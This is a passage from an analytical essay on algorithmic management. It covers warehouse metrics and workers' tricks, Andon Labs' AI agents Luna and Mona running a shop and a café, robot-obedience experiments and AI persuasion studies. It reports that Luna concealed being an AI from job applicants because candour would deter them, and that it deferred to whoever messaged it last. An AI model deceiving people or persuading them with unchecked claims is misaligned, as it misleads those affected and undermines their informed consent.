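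Autonomy and stress are harder to measure, and most of the evidence is self-reported. *Algorithmic Management and the Future of Human Work* (2025) finds that some workers like that the software seems objective, but many feel less in control and less sure what their employer expects. One picker told Cheon and Erickson that reaching 99.6% of the rate still counted as underperforming unless the manager accepted an excuse. Some Uber drivers, by contrast, felt independent because they could choose what to do at each step of the job.

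In the OECD survey, 60% of managers said the tools had improved their own decisions, yet nearly two-thirds of those using them had at least one concern. The most common concern, held by 28%, was that nobody was clearly accountable for a wrong decision, and 27% thought the tools did not adequately protect workers' health. American managers tended to believe the software reduced bias, while European and Japanese managers were more likely to think it had no effect or increased bias.

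How much freedom workers have over their hours depends a lot on how a company sets up the software. Kellogg and colleagues cite a comparison of platforms offering similar small tasks. Workers on Mechanical Turk competed for each task and had to be constantly on call, while CloudFactory controlled the flow of tasks, which let its workers choose their hours more freely.

### How workers resist

Warehouse workers have found many ways to score well without doing the work the score is supposed to measure. If a picker's next items are too far apart, she can log out of her scanner and wait five minutes while the system reassigns those items to someone else. She will probably get a better route when she logs back in. A worker with ten copies of a book can scan one copy ten times and shelve them all in a single pile, which makes him look very fast. Another worker used the printer on her cart to print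 barcodes for items and shelves, then scanned them where she stood. Friends scan items at each other's stations so that short breaks don't register.

Cheon and Erickson compare these tricks with the "work games" that the sociologist Michael Burawoy observed in a factory, where workers competed to beat their quotas. The games relieved boredom and gave workers some sense of control, but also increased production. Cheon and Erickson doubt that Amazon will try to stop most of the tricks, because they keep rates high. Amazon is less tolerant of tricks that reduce work. One worker had friends who lost their jobs immediately when managers caught them sitting in the break room while clocked in.

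Platforms have responded to gaming with secrecy. One large marketplace for skilled freelancers replaced its visible star ratings with a score it did not explain, so workers could no longer tell what they were being judged on. To stop freelancers from taking their clients elsewhere, Upwork, another marketplace, used software that scanned their chats for words such as "Skype" and "email" and reminded them that they had agreed to stay on the platform.

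If a platform raises fares when drivers are scarce, a group of drivers could in principle push fares up by logging off at the same time. This requires trust among people who may never have met, because a driver who stays online while the others log off gets the higher fare without the wait.

These tricks change what the system records without changing the company's goal. In a warehouse they may even raise the target, because Amazon bases its expectations on what the team appears to achieve, so workers who inflate their own rates could make the job harder for those who don't. A union can bargain over the target itself. Complaints about speed and injuries have helped drive organising campaigns at Amazon warehouses in New York, Kentucky, Florida, Alabama and Missouri, and in 2024 the Amazon Labor Union voted to affiliate with the Teamsters, a much larger union.

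## AI agents that hire and manage staff

The software that directs drivers and pickers does only part of a manager's job. It doesn't interview applicants, and it can't ask a worker why she was late and decide whether to believe her. In 2026 a small company called Andon Labs began testing whether an AI agent could do the whole job, including hiring people and deciding whether to dismiss them.

Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund founded Andon Labs in 2023. The company puts AI agents in charge of real businesses to see what goes wrong. Y Combinator, one of its investors, hosts a recruitment page, *Andon Labs*, that gives the company's aim as building organisations "without humans in the loop". The first business was a vending machine in the office of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude language models. Two later businesses, a shop and a café, have human staff. This fits Petersson's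 view, reported in NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store*, that a shortage of physical labour will hold AI back.

### A shop in San Francisco

Andon Labs took a three-year lease, at $7,500 a month, on a shop in Cow Hollow, an expensive part of San Francisco. It gave an agent named Luna, which runs on Claude models, $100,000, a corporate credit card and internet access, and told it to open a shop and make a profit. Luna also had email, a phone line and access to the shop's security cameras, and it messaged staff on Slack. Luna chose to sell books, candles, prints, games and branded clothes, set the prices and opening hours, and commissioned a mural. The shop, Andon Market, opened on 1 April 2026. Customers pick up a corded telephone near the till to speak to Luna.

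A separate program continuously compares Luna's actions with its instructions and alerts Andon Labs if Luna breaks a rule, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026). Staff at the lab, whom Luna calls the Board, can then step in through Slack. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's own name, claims that Luna makes dozens of decisions a day on suppliers, prices, stock and staff schedules, mostly without human input, and asks the Board when a tool breaks or it is unsure of the strategy. The post is weak evidence of Luna's independence because it is Luna's own account, but Luna did fill the shelves and find the staff.

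Andon Labs, rather than Luna, legally employs the shop's staff, with guaranteed pay and the usual legal protections. Fortune (2026) reports that the company added "For now" to its promise that "no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone".

KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna said in April it could make a profit within three months, but the founders told the station this was unlikely. Five months after the start, the balance had fallen to $61,186. Petersson attributes some of the loss to how Luna managed people. But five months' rent comes to $37,500, nearly all of the drop, so if Luna paid the rent from this account, the shop was otherwise close to breaking even.

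### Hiring

Luna took about five minutes to set up profiles on LinkedIn, Indeed and Craigslist and advertise for staff. About a hundred people applied, according to Vedomosti's *ИИ научился увольнять* (2026), and Luna invited 20 of them to a video call. The calls lasted 5 to 15 minutes, and Luna did most of the talking. It rejected computer science and physics students because they had never worked in a shop, and offered some other applicants a job after a single call.

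Luna didn't tell applicants that it was an AI unless the subject came up. When one of them remarked that Luna's camera was off, it replied that it was an AI and had no face. Vedomosti reports that many others finished the interview thinking they had spoken to a person. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, Luna said it didn't mention being an AI in the job advertisement because that would "confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants".

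Not telling applicants that it was an AI was a sensible way for Luna to fill the posts, but it was also a way to get people to accept a manager they might have refused. In the die-rolling experiment by Köbis and colleagues, people could give a machine the goal of profit without mentioning lying. Similarly, Andon Labs asked for a profitable shop, and Luna worked out for itself that fewer people would apply if it was candid.

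Luna also set the pay, and the business magazine Success reports that Luna paid the women $2 an hour less than the man it hired. With so few employees, the gap may have had an innocent cause. *The Leniency Was the Leash* (2026), a LobsterBlog newsletter that summarises Andon Labs' research, says the lab's agents paid above the market rate and raised their offers when people asked, so a man who haggled would have been paid more than a woman who didn't. The same can happen under a human manager who gives in to haggling.

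### Orders, rotas and days off

Once the shop was open, Luna went through the camera footage, found an employee looking at a phone during a quiet hour, and changed the employee handbook to deal with phones. Success describes no request from the lab for such a rule. If there was none, Luna identified the behaviour as a problem and issued a standing order to stop it on its own initiative, which is a large part of a shop manager's job.

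Luna could also be abrupt. One afternoon an employee who was alone in the shop messaged that they were heading out and would be back soon. Luna answered "STOP, please do not leave", and told the employee to turn round if they had already gone. In a later note to the Board, quoted in Mint's *First time an AI boss fires a human?*, Luna wrote that the camera showed an empty shop with the door open and the sign lit, and called this a significant performance issue. Luna had given a clear order, but all it could do about the empty shop was write another message.

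The agent was poor at ordinary planning. On the day after the opening, it lost the staff rota and emailed every employee to ask whether anyone could come in. The Jo AI, a news digest, reports that the agent once scheduled nobody for three days and then apologised.

Luna was also very bad at refusing people. It and the agent that runs Andon Labs' café approved all 26 requests they received for time off, according to Andon Labs figures summarised by TechFeed, a Japanese technology site. LobsterBlog adds that seven of the requests came with less than 48 hours' notice and left the shop closed. When an employee wanted to save for a car by working every day in May, Luna agreed, although California may require an employer to pay extra for a seventh day in a row. Luna later wrote that it had been "optimizing for feeling like a good employer rather than being one".

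In June two doctors from a Boston hospital tried to buy something while Luna was offline. The employee on duty could not take cash, card or online payment, because nobody had authorised it. The doctors exchanged emails with Luna for about two weeks. Payment links failed, instructions contradicted one another, and the mugs they ordered arrived broken. Most shop managers leave somebody in charge when they go home, but Luna apparently had not, so the shop could not sell anything while the agent was offline.

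### The dismissal

On 14 August 2026 Andon Labs announced in a post titled "AI bosses are slow to fire and quick to hire" that Luna had dismissed an employee. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) quotes the lab's claim that this was the first time, to its knowledge, that an AI boss had fired a human. The lab admitted in the same passage that it had needed to remind Luna to act. The claim holds only for language models acting as managers. As Profile's *ИИ-агент впервые уволил человека* points out, other automated systems had already ended people's work, mostly that of temporary workers under algorithmic management, and Uber's app could deactivate a driver years earlier.

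Andon Labs asked Luna whether the shop had basic rules for its staff. It had none, and Luna immediately wrote a full handbook. Under the attendance policy, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days could bring a formal written warning, and an employee who was repeatedly late after that could lose hours or be dismissed.

Luna then lost track of the policy. A language model works from the text it is given, and over several months a shop generates far more text than a model can take in at once. The surrounding program has to store the rest, and the agent has to look it up. Luna didn't look up the policy because an employee's message about a late bus doesn't mention that Luna once wrote a rule on the subject.

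One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts and once, working alone on a Sunday, opened the shop 68 minutes late. On another day the employee promised to arrive at 10.45. Luna replied that this was no problem and there was no need to rush, and the employee clocked in at 11.08. According to TechFeed, Luna formally recorded only six of the 17 late arrivals. Better memory might not have helped much, because the policy counted only unexcused lateness and Luna kept excusing it.

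Eventually Andon Labs told Luna to search its memory for the handbook. Luna found the policy and proposed a documented verbal warning rather than dismissal, because no earlier formal step was on file. But it added that it was "ready to go further if you see cause I'm underweighting".

A member of the lab's staff replied that there had already been several formal conversations with the employee, which TechFeed says included a written warning. The staff member also wrote that something seemed to go wrong on every shift the employee worked, and asked Luna to think about "if this is really the right fit". Petersson later told TIME that this was a leading question that signalled the outcome he wanted, according to The Indian Express's summary of the TIME article.

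Luna reviewed the record again and recommended dismissing the employee, citing lateness, breaches of the spending rules (the employee had bought snacks on the company card), failure to follow instructions and general unreliability. It also offered the alternative of a final written warning with two weeks to improve. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried out the dismissal in July. The employee seems to have left the shop empty after the decision but before the departure, because Luna's note about it refers to "the separation already greenlit".

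Published accounts disagree on some details. The Next Web says that Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, while Andon Labs says that it was running Claude Opus 4.8 at the time. The Next Web may have named an earlier model, since the lab changes models as new ones come out, and Luna also ran on Claude Fable 5 in July. The Next Web also says that Luna had been issuing warnings and arranging extra training for months, which seems to conflict with Luna's statement that no formal step was on file. The lab's staff probably gave the earlier warnings without telling Luna.

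The message from the lab's staff told Luna that the employee had received a written warning, and it hinted that the lab wanted the employee gone. Luna's own policy allowed dismissal if lateness continued after a written warning, so a careful human manager who learned of the warning might well have changed her mind too. Luna received both the fact and the hint before it changed its recommendation, so nobody can tell from the log which one caused the change.

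Petersson says that a human manager would have fired the employee much sooner, and that the lab would have stepped in if the decision had been illegal or unethical. Felix Carson, another employee at the shop, agrees that a human would have acted sooner. He also told TIME that he found working for an AI repellent and did it because he needed a job.

Under the four tests, Luna is a delegate in the daily running of the shop. Andon Labs set the goal of making a profit, Luna chooses the orders, and the lab can cancel any of them. In the dismissal, however, Luna was strictly an adviser. It chose dismissal only after the lab had made clear which choice was welcome, and it sent its recommendation to the lab, not to the employee. Andon Labs gave the command to leave, and people enforced it.

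### The same case with other models

Andon Labs then replayed the case with seven current language models, three times each. Four recommended dismissal every time. GPT-5.6 Terra, one of OpenAI's models, never did, and the lab has not said why. More capable models generally chose dismissal more consistently. Andon Labs concluded that most models would have done the same as Luna.

Three runs per model are too few to rank individual models reliably. A model that recommends dismissal half the time will do so in all three runs one time in eight. The replay also gave the models a case that people had already noticed, whereas Luna's failure was that it didn't notice. A model that gives a firm answer when asked about a late employee might have overlooked him for just as long.

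After the announcement, a user of the social network X guessed that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, would never have fired anyone. Andon Labs tested it, and it recommended dismissal in 20% of runs. This low figure is slightly puzzling because critics had called GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning that it agreed too readily with its users. A model that simply agreed with the user should have followed the hint and recommended dismissal nearly every time. Perhaps GPT-4o tended to avoid unkindness to anyone, including an employee who was not in the conversation.

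When Luna looked for a replacement, one applicant had several warning signs, including frequent job changes. Andon Labs replayed this decision too, and the models recommended hiring the applicant in all 21 runs, treating the job changes as a sign of broad experience. After the lab reminded them how the dismissed employee had behaved, the models recommended checking references first in 18 of the 21 runs.

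Luna could not reach any of the applicant's references. It gave the applicant a paid trial shift anyway and again recommended hiring, as did the models in 17 of 21 replays. The applicant was turned down only because Andon Labs required at least one reference to check out. The models had accepted the lab's suggestion that references mattered and asked for them, but a failed check usually did not change their recommendation.

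Andon Labs also tested how models weigh employees' interests against those of the business. According to the newsletter LobsterBlog, GLM 5.2, a Chinese model, favored the employees in 63% of cases, while GPT-5.6 Sol favored the business in 74%. LobsterBlog gives no details of the cases, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but the wide gap suggests that an owner's choice of model affects how staff are managed.

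### A café in Stockholm

In mid-April 2026, Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm managed by Mona, an AI agent that runs on Google's Gemini. Business Today's *No human here, AI is the boss! Inside Stockholm's unusual cafe* (2026) reports that Mona set the menu and handles ordering, finances and supplier contracts. It also hired the café's first employee, after advertising the job, reading the applications and holding the interviews itself.

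Mona had more trouble than Luna dealing with outside organizations. Many Swedish companies ask for BankID, a digital proof of identity that only a person can have. Vedomosti reports that Mona signed a three-year electricity contract with Vattenfall because the company did not require BankID, and never looked for the cheapest supplier. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* reported in May that the café had taken more than $5,700 in sales and had less than $5,000 of its original budget left.

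A barista who works for the AI chatbot Mona told the news agency AFP that he got the job after a 30-minute interview and that the pay is good. But he said Mona messages him at all hours of the night, forgets his holiday requests and regularly asks him to pay for purchases out of his own pocket (Nova News, *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?*). The lab said it would have stepped in if Mona had offered poor pay.

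Mona doesn't seem harsh, but it does not sleep, and it will message staff at any hour unless someone tells it that a message at three in the morning is an imposition. The barista can ignore the message, but he can't easily know whether his manager will hold it against him. Approval for a holiday is also worth little if the manager has forgotten it by the time the holiday comes.

The staff have corrected some of Mona's orders to suppliers. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs on Mona's order of 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When the staff pointed this out, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also bought 22.5 kilograms of tinned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. The baristas put such purchases on a shelf where customers could see them and named it the "Hall of Shame".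 Unlike most employees, they could mock their manager's mistakes in front of customers and keep their jobs, presumably because they knew that Mona would not mind and that Andon Labs was their real employer.

The four tests give much the same result as in San Francisco. Andon Labs set the goal and can cancel Mona's decisions, and Mona chooses most of the orders. It is less clear what enforces those orders. Across both businesses, staff arrived late without an excuse 27 times, and neither agent issued a warning. The baristas seem to follow Mona's instructions because that is the job and the pay is good, and they object when an instruction makes no sense.

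### Agents that hire by the task

RentAHuman.ai, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents post paid tasks for people to do. The number of sign-ups on such a site is a poor measure of how much hiring happens there, because people who sign up have only offered to work. An agent has hired someone only if it posted a task and a person completed it and was paid. Even then, the task may not have been the agent's idea, because someone may have told it exactly what to post.

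A posted task is also an offer, not a command, since people who ignore it lose only the fee. Once someone accepts, the agent's instructions have more force because she may not be paid if she ignores them, which gives the agent roughly the power a customer has over a tradesman. These jobs differ most from those at Andon Market in who can cancel an order. Luna's staff know that Andon Labs is responsible for it and can complain to the lab, but someone who accepts a task from an agent online may never find out whom the agent is acting for or whether anyone is monitoring its requests.

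### Whether the agents manage or only agree

The reports from Andon Market support describing Luna either as a lax and forgetful manager or as an assistant that agrees with whoever wrote to it last. It agreed when employees asked for days off or said they would be late, and it agreed when the lab hinted that an employee should go.

The lab's earlier work gives the second description some support. In a project with Anthropic, a Claude agent ran a small shop in the company's lunchroom, and employees talked it into selling them tungsten cubes at a loss. A later version with a better model and better tools mostly stopped losing money, but The Next Web reports that Anthropic still found it worryingly naive about contracts and impostors.

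But an agent that only agreed with people would not have turned down physics students who wanted a job, made a rule about phones or ordered an employee back to the shop. GPT-5.6 Terra also did not recommend dismissal when given a case that led four other models to recommend it every time. The models that kept recommending the doubtful applicant did so after the lab had given them a clear reason for caution. The Next Web goes too far when it says that every important decision Luna has made followed a human prompt, because choosing the staff was an important decision that did not.

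Human shop managers also take hints from head office, and many would dismiss an employee if their superiors asked whether he was really the right fit, so deference to the lab does not by itself show that Luna was not managing. Luna differs from them in that it did not raise the matter itself, even after months of evidence. It readily gives orders when something needs doing in the shop, but it seldom acts against the interests of the person it is talking to unless somebody above it asks. News Anyway describes another incident in July, when Luna was running on Fable 5. An employee said they would be half an hour late, sent nothing further and opened the shop after 91 minutes. Luna had told the employee not to stress, and recorded no issue.

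Andon Labs compared models, but a more informative experiment would keep the model and the employee's record fixed and change what the staff say. In one version, the staff would report the earlier warnings without asking whether the employee was the right fit. In another, they would argue for keeping him. If the recommendation followed the staff's comments, the staff would be making the decision and the model would be writing it up, whereas if it followed the record, the model would be judging the case.

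Whichever description is right, the leniency may not last. Petersson told TIME that companies increasingly train models to pursue goals, and to do so more ruthlessly, and that people may not want to live in a future where such models can fire them. Gilman (2025) reported in *Your manager might be asking AI whether or not they should fire you* that human managers already consult chatbots on personnel decisions, so there is some demand for help with the unpleasant parts of the job. An owner who finds Luna too soft could also make changes without waiting for new training methods. He could switch to a model that more often sides with the business, and have a program check the attendance records every Monday and prompt the agent to say what it intends to do about them.

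## Whether people obey machines

Luna's staff mostly did what it asked, but Andon Labs was paying them, so it is hard to tell whether they were obeying Luna or working for the wage. Psychologists who study obedience remove the wage. They give people an unpleasant task, tell them they may stop at any time, and have either a person or a robot press them to continue.

### The same orders from a person and a robot

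The American psychologist Stanley Milgram devised the method. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) describes the experiment he published in 1963, for which he brought 40 men aged 20 to 50 to a laboratory at Yale University. Each man believed he was helping with research on learning. He played the "teacher", and an actor played the "learner". Whenever the learner made a mistake, the teacher had to give him an electric shock, working up a row of switches from 15 to 450 volts. The shocks were fake, but the teacher did not know that. If he hesitated, a man playing the experimenter used fixed phrases, or prods, such as "The experiment requires that you continue." According to the British Psychological Society, 26 of 40 participants in one version of the study went on to the highest level.

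That prod is very close to a pure command, because it gives the teacher no reason to think the shocks are harmless or useful.

Cormier, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?*, used a tedious task instead of shocks. At the University of Manitoba, participants changed file names from .jpg to .png by hand, in batches that grew from ten files to thousands. A 27-year-old actor in a lab coat ran the session for half of them, and a Nao, a humanoid robot 58 centimetres tall with a childlike voice, ran it for the rest. The experimenters told participants three times that they could leave whenever they felt they had supplied enough data. If someone tried to leave, the actor or robot replied "Please continue. We need more data", and then used up to three firmer prods if the person insisted, the last of them taken from Milgram. Anyone who still wanted to leave after all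 four prods could go, and anyone still renaming files after 80 minutes counted as obedient.

Among the actor's participants, 86% kept renaming files to the end, compared with 46% of the robot's. In the World Economic Forum's *Can robots be managers, too?* (2014), two of the researchers write that they had expected people to ignore the robot, but people argued with it and proposed compromises. Some said afterwards that they had carried on even though they thought the robot might be broken.

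The experiment was small. The percentages are consistent with 12 of 14 people obeying the human and six of 13 obeying the robot. That is a gap of 40 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4 points to about 65. If people were equally ready to obey either, chance would produce a gap this large in about one experiment in 20. If one more person had obeyed the robot, the difference would not have been statistically significant by the usual test. The result is decent evidence that the human had more authority, but the size of the difference is very uncertain.

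Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues (2016), in *Please continue, we need more data*, tried other machines in the same role. With a disc-shaped robot, like those that vacuum floors, 38% of people continued to the end, and with a computer server that had lights and sounds, 50% did. They found no effect of the robot's body, or of whether it seemed to act on its own. They again report 86% for the human and 46% for the Nao, so these figures presumably come from the same sessions and are not a second confirmation.

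A group in Poland repeated the file-renaming task with Pepper, a larger humanoid robot. In *Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance* (2025), Maj, Grzyb and colleagues report that 63% of people obeyed the robot and 75% obeyed a human. As in the Canadian study, more people obeyed the human, but the gap was much narrower. With fewer than about 110 people in each group, a 12-point gap would be within the range that chance often produces.

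The robot's participants also got less done. SWPS University, where the researchers work, reports that people renamed 224 files on average under the robot and 355 under a human, and took 82 seconds per file instead of 23. The time per file exaggerates the difference, probably because a few very slow people pulled the average up. At 82 seconds each, 224 files would take more than five hours. But output was still 37% lower under the robot, while the share of people who obeyed was only about a sixth lower. Some of those who stayed to the end under the robot were probably disobeying by working slowly, which let them avoid an argument.

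Haring and colleagues found a bigger difference with a harder task. Participants looked for targets in blurry radar images, and when they asked to stop, a coach urged them to keep practising. Civilians continued for 21.5 minutes on average with a human coach and for less than ten with a robot. Military cadets, who are used to taking orders, lasted about 28 minutes with the human but only 8 to 11 with the robots, about as long as the civilians.

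Schneeberger and colleagues, by contrast, found no difference. They had an instructor on a screen ask people to do up to 18 increasingly embarrassing things, such as doing the chicken dance. About 45% completed all 18, whether the instructor was a real person on video chat or an animated character. Perhaps a human loses some authority on a screen. If so, people were obeyed more than robots in the other experiments partly because they were in the room, and a remote manager would not have that advantage.

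### Orders to do harm

Grzyb, Maj and Doliński (2023), in *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm*, used electric shocks again but stopped at the tenth button, 150 volts, for ethical reasons. A professor gave the orders to 20 people and a robot gave them to another 20. In each group, 18 people pressed all ten buttons. Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to* adds that the two people who refused the professor did so at buttons 7 and 9, and the two who refused the robot both did so at button 8.

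The researchers concluded that it made no difference who gave the orders. But with 20 people in each group, the true difference could be as large as 20 percentage points in either direction. The shortened procedure makes differences even harder to detect, because nearly everyone completes it. An earlier Polish study with a human experimenter had also found 90% obedience. A robot with much less authority than a professor might therefore get the same result up to the tenth switch, and the difference would appear only at higher voltages, where Milgram's participants began to refuse in larger numbers. The study does show that most people will follow a robot's order to hurt someone, at least in a university laboratory.

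Lanz, Briker and Gerpott studied a situation closer to office life, in which a supervisor gives unethical instructions. The title of their paper, cited in the review *Unraveling Human-AI Teaming* (2025), states that employees adhere more to such instructions from a human than from an AI. Both this and the Polish result could hold if people obey machines a good deal but obey humans more. The finding also qualifies the worry, raised by the experiments of Köbis and colleagues, that machines make wrongdoing easier because they rarely refuse a dishonest request. A machine may be more compliant than a person as a subordinate but less effective as a boss, so a manager who wanted people to do something wrong might have more success asking them himself.

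### Whose authority the robot has

In these experiments, a university recruited the participants and a researcher introduced the robot as the one running the session. *Authoritative Robots*, a discussion of this research, points out that people will see a robot as authoritative only if researchers present it as a legitimate experimenter or connect it to a human authority. People who obey the robot may therefore be obeying the university.

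The Canadian experiment shows signs of this. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss*, the researchers told participants they were helping the engineering department test its new robot, and noted that people might transfer the authority from the robot to a person. Someone who wanted to help the engineers had a reason to stay, whatever the robot said. A hidden operator in the next room controlled the robot's speech and gestures, and the researchers had written its prods. The robot was therefore a relay under the four tests, though participants believed it was a very intelligent machine.

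The problem affects the measured level of obedience more than the comparison between human and robot. The actor in the lab coat also had the university's authority behind them, so the gap between 86% and 46% still suggests that people obey a human more readily than a robot with the same backing. But the 46% alone does not measure how many people would obey a robot that nobody had vouched for.

Agrawal and Williams, in *Would You Obey an Aggressive Robot*, came closer to that situation. They stationed a PR2, a wheeled robot with two arms, as a guard at the exit of a building, where it told people what to do in varying tones and with movements of its arms and body. Nobody had told passers-by that the robot had any authority, yet about 60% complied. Those who complied saw it as less aggressive than those who refused did. Still, a passer-by could assume that whoever ran the building had put the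 robot there.

University of Toronto's *Humanoid robots that behave with less authority are more persuasive* describes an experiment in which Saunderson and Nejat varied a robot's authority. Thirty-two people did attention and memory tasks with a Pepper robot, which tried to get them to change their answers. For half, Pepper was the experimenter and controlled their rewards and penalties, and no human was in the room. For the rest, Saunderson was the experimenter and Pepper only assisted. People took Pepper's suggestions about 60% of the time when it was the assistant. When it was in charge, men took them about 25% of the time and women about 45%, according to Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?* With 16 people in each condition, the difference between men and women could easily be due to chance.

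The robot was less influential when it had more authority, possibly because people resent a machine that has power over them. Another explanation is that the assistant still had a human behind it, so people had more reason to take it seriously. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because Pepper gained authority and lost its human colleague at the same time. It also measured whether people took advice, not whether they obeyed, so a robot boss that is poor at changing people's minds might still be able to get them to rename files.

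Although the machines in these experiments borrowed their authority, the experiments are a fair model of workplaces where a known institution has put a machine in charge. A shift supervisor gets her authority from the firm, and so does the software that sends a picker to aisle 14. The experiments are very weak evidence about a machine that gave orders on its own initiative, because it would have no institution to vouch for it unless it deceived people about whom it worked for.

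### Following a machine's judgement

People can also go along with a machine because they think it knows better, or because they don't want to differ from the group. The best-known case of misplaced trust is an experiment by Robinette and colleagues (2016). Schneier, in *People Trust Robots, Even When They Don't Inspire Trust*, recounts how 42 volunteers followed a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room, where they expected to fill in a survey. For some, the robot first went into the wrong room and circled twice, while for others it stopped moving and an experimenter said it had broken down. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke and had the robot point out a way out. Science in Poland reports that most people followed it even when it pointed to a dark room with no visible exit.

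The volunteers had just seen the robot fail, so they were not relying on its record. The label and the alarm may have mattered more. In smoke, people have little time to think, and a machine that looks built for emergencies gives them a plan when they have none. Some may also have guessed that the fire was staged and that following the robot was part of the study. But people in a real evacuation are under even more pressure to follow any person or machine that seems able to lead them out.

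Mistakes do more damage when people have time to notice them. Humanoid Guide's *Pepper study finds expressive errors erode humanoid robot trust* describes an experiment in which a Pepper robot discussed joint decisions with each of 50 people. In some conversations it gave sound advice, and in others it interrupted or made illogical suggestions. The errors reduced trust in the robot and its influence. People in a calm conversation can compare the robot's suggestions with their own views, which the volunteers in the smoke could hardly do.

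Expertise plays no part in experiments on conformity, because the right answer is obvious. The psychologist Solomon Asch showed in the 1950s that some people will misjudge the length of a line if everyone else in the room does. In 2018 Anna-Lisa Vollmer and colleagues repeated the test with a group of Nao robots that gave wrong answers. Children aged seven to nine gave in to the robots. Adults did not, although Bielefeld University reports that other people would have influenced them in the same situation. Vollmer suggested that the robots may have been too small to impress adults.

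The adult result may not generalize. In an earlier version with Nao robots, adults did conform when the right answer was ambiguous, and a later paper, cited in *Asch Meets HRI* (2023), is titled "Adults still can't resist". Most workplace instructions are closer to the ambiguous case than to judging which of two lines is longer. A courier, for example, can't tell whether the app has sent her by the fastest route.

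### Persuasion compared with command

Robots have usually done worse than people at giving orders, but language models now persuade better than people do, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the experiments on opinions, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or an AI, and then rated it again. The chats in the first study lasted a median of 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

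The researchers tried hard to find humans who could win. They held a tournament among 1,154 online workers and kept roughly the best tenth. They recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues and were paid to research them. They also hired professional canvassers at £140 an hour. Most of these groups competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | How far they moved opinion, in points | How much further AI moved it |
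|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. It only narrowed the gap. The elite debaters wrote 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did exactly as well as the coached debaters, with a margin of error of less than two points.

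Much of the AI's advantage therefore seems to come from how much it can say. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation when it could say as much as it liked, and about 12 when it was limited. Across all the groups, the number of claims closely predicted how far opinions moved, and did so better than the number of accurate claims. People could barely tell which persuaders were making things up.

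The AI also persuaded people to give money. In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the AI raised donations by about 21 pence per person and the canvassers raised them by about 7 pence.

The donors were free to refuse, so they were persuaded rather than commanded. But someone who wants social power may not care about the difference if people do what he wants. Persuasion also saves him the work of enforcing orders, and it doesn't require the authority to give them. An agent that could persuade staff to accept a new rota would rarely have to order them to.

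However, persuasion has limits that commands do not. It takes time, and a system that issues five orders a second can't make 37 claims in favour of each. It also wears off: when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. An employer who needs the same thing done every morning would have to persuade people repeatedly, whereas a standing order stays in force until cancelled.

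The studies of persuasion and command tested different kinds of machines, so they don't show that machines are inherently good at persuading and bad at commanding. The persuasion studies used advanced language models from 2025 and 2026 with no limit on how much they wrote, while the commands came mostly from small robots repeating a few prods. In the Canadian experiment, participants argued and proposed compromises, and the robot's hidden operator had a more limited set of replies than the human experimenter. A language model in the same role could answer each objection at length. I expect it would keep more people renaming files, though partly by persuading them, since "We need more data" is already a reason as well as an order.

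### What changes when refusal costs money

In almost all these experiments, people who disobeyed lost nothing, whereas an employee who refuses can lose a shift, a bonus or the job. A courier who would walk out on a Nao may still follow an app that can close her account. The laboratory figures therefore probably understate how many employees would obey a machine. They are weaker evidence of how willingly people would obey, or for how long. An 80-minute session is too short for anyone to organise with colleagues or to learn a system's weaknesses, as the pickers who log out of their scanners have done.

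*Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025) describes an experiment in which human managers or specially trained AI managers scored people's work as they did it, and the scores determined their wages. The AI managers scored more harshly, so wages under them were 40% lower. People with human managers felt unfairly treated when their score fell short of their own assessment. This shortfall mattered less to people with AI managers, and because motivation depended on perceived fairness, they stayed motivated despite the lower pay.

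People may see a harsh score from a person as a slight but one from a machine as a measurement. If so, an employer could use a machine to cut pay with less resentment than a human manager would cause. But the participants were accepting an evaluation, which is easier than obeying an order they object to, and they did not have to live on the wages. The result also seems to conflict with the Polish study, where people worked less under a robot. An important difference is that the robot pressed people to continue a task they disliked, while the machine in the pay study judged their work.

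Accounts from workplaces suggest that a machine's instructions become hard to refuse even when nobody calls them orders. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) quotes workers who said the AI systems that assigned their work were presumed to be correct. Workers followed the output by default, and departing from it had negative consequences. They had also lost the managers and colleagues with whom they used to negotiate exceptions. Managers saw non-compliance as disrupting everyone else's work, while those lower down felt they were taking direction from a system they had little part in shaping. These are self-reports, but they are consistent with practice in the warehouses, where a picker has to explain her idle minutes to a manager who already has the record.

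### What raises and lowers compliance

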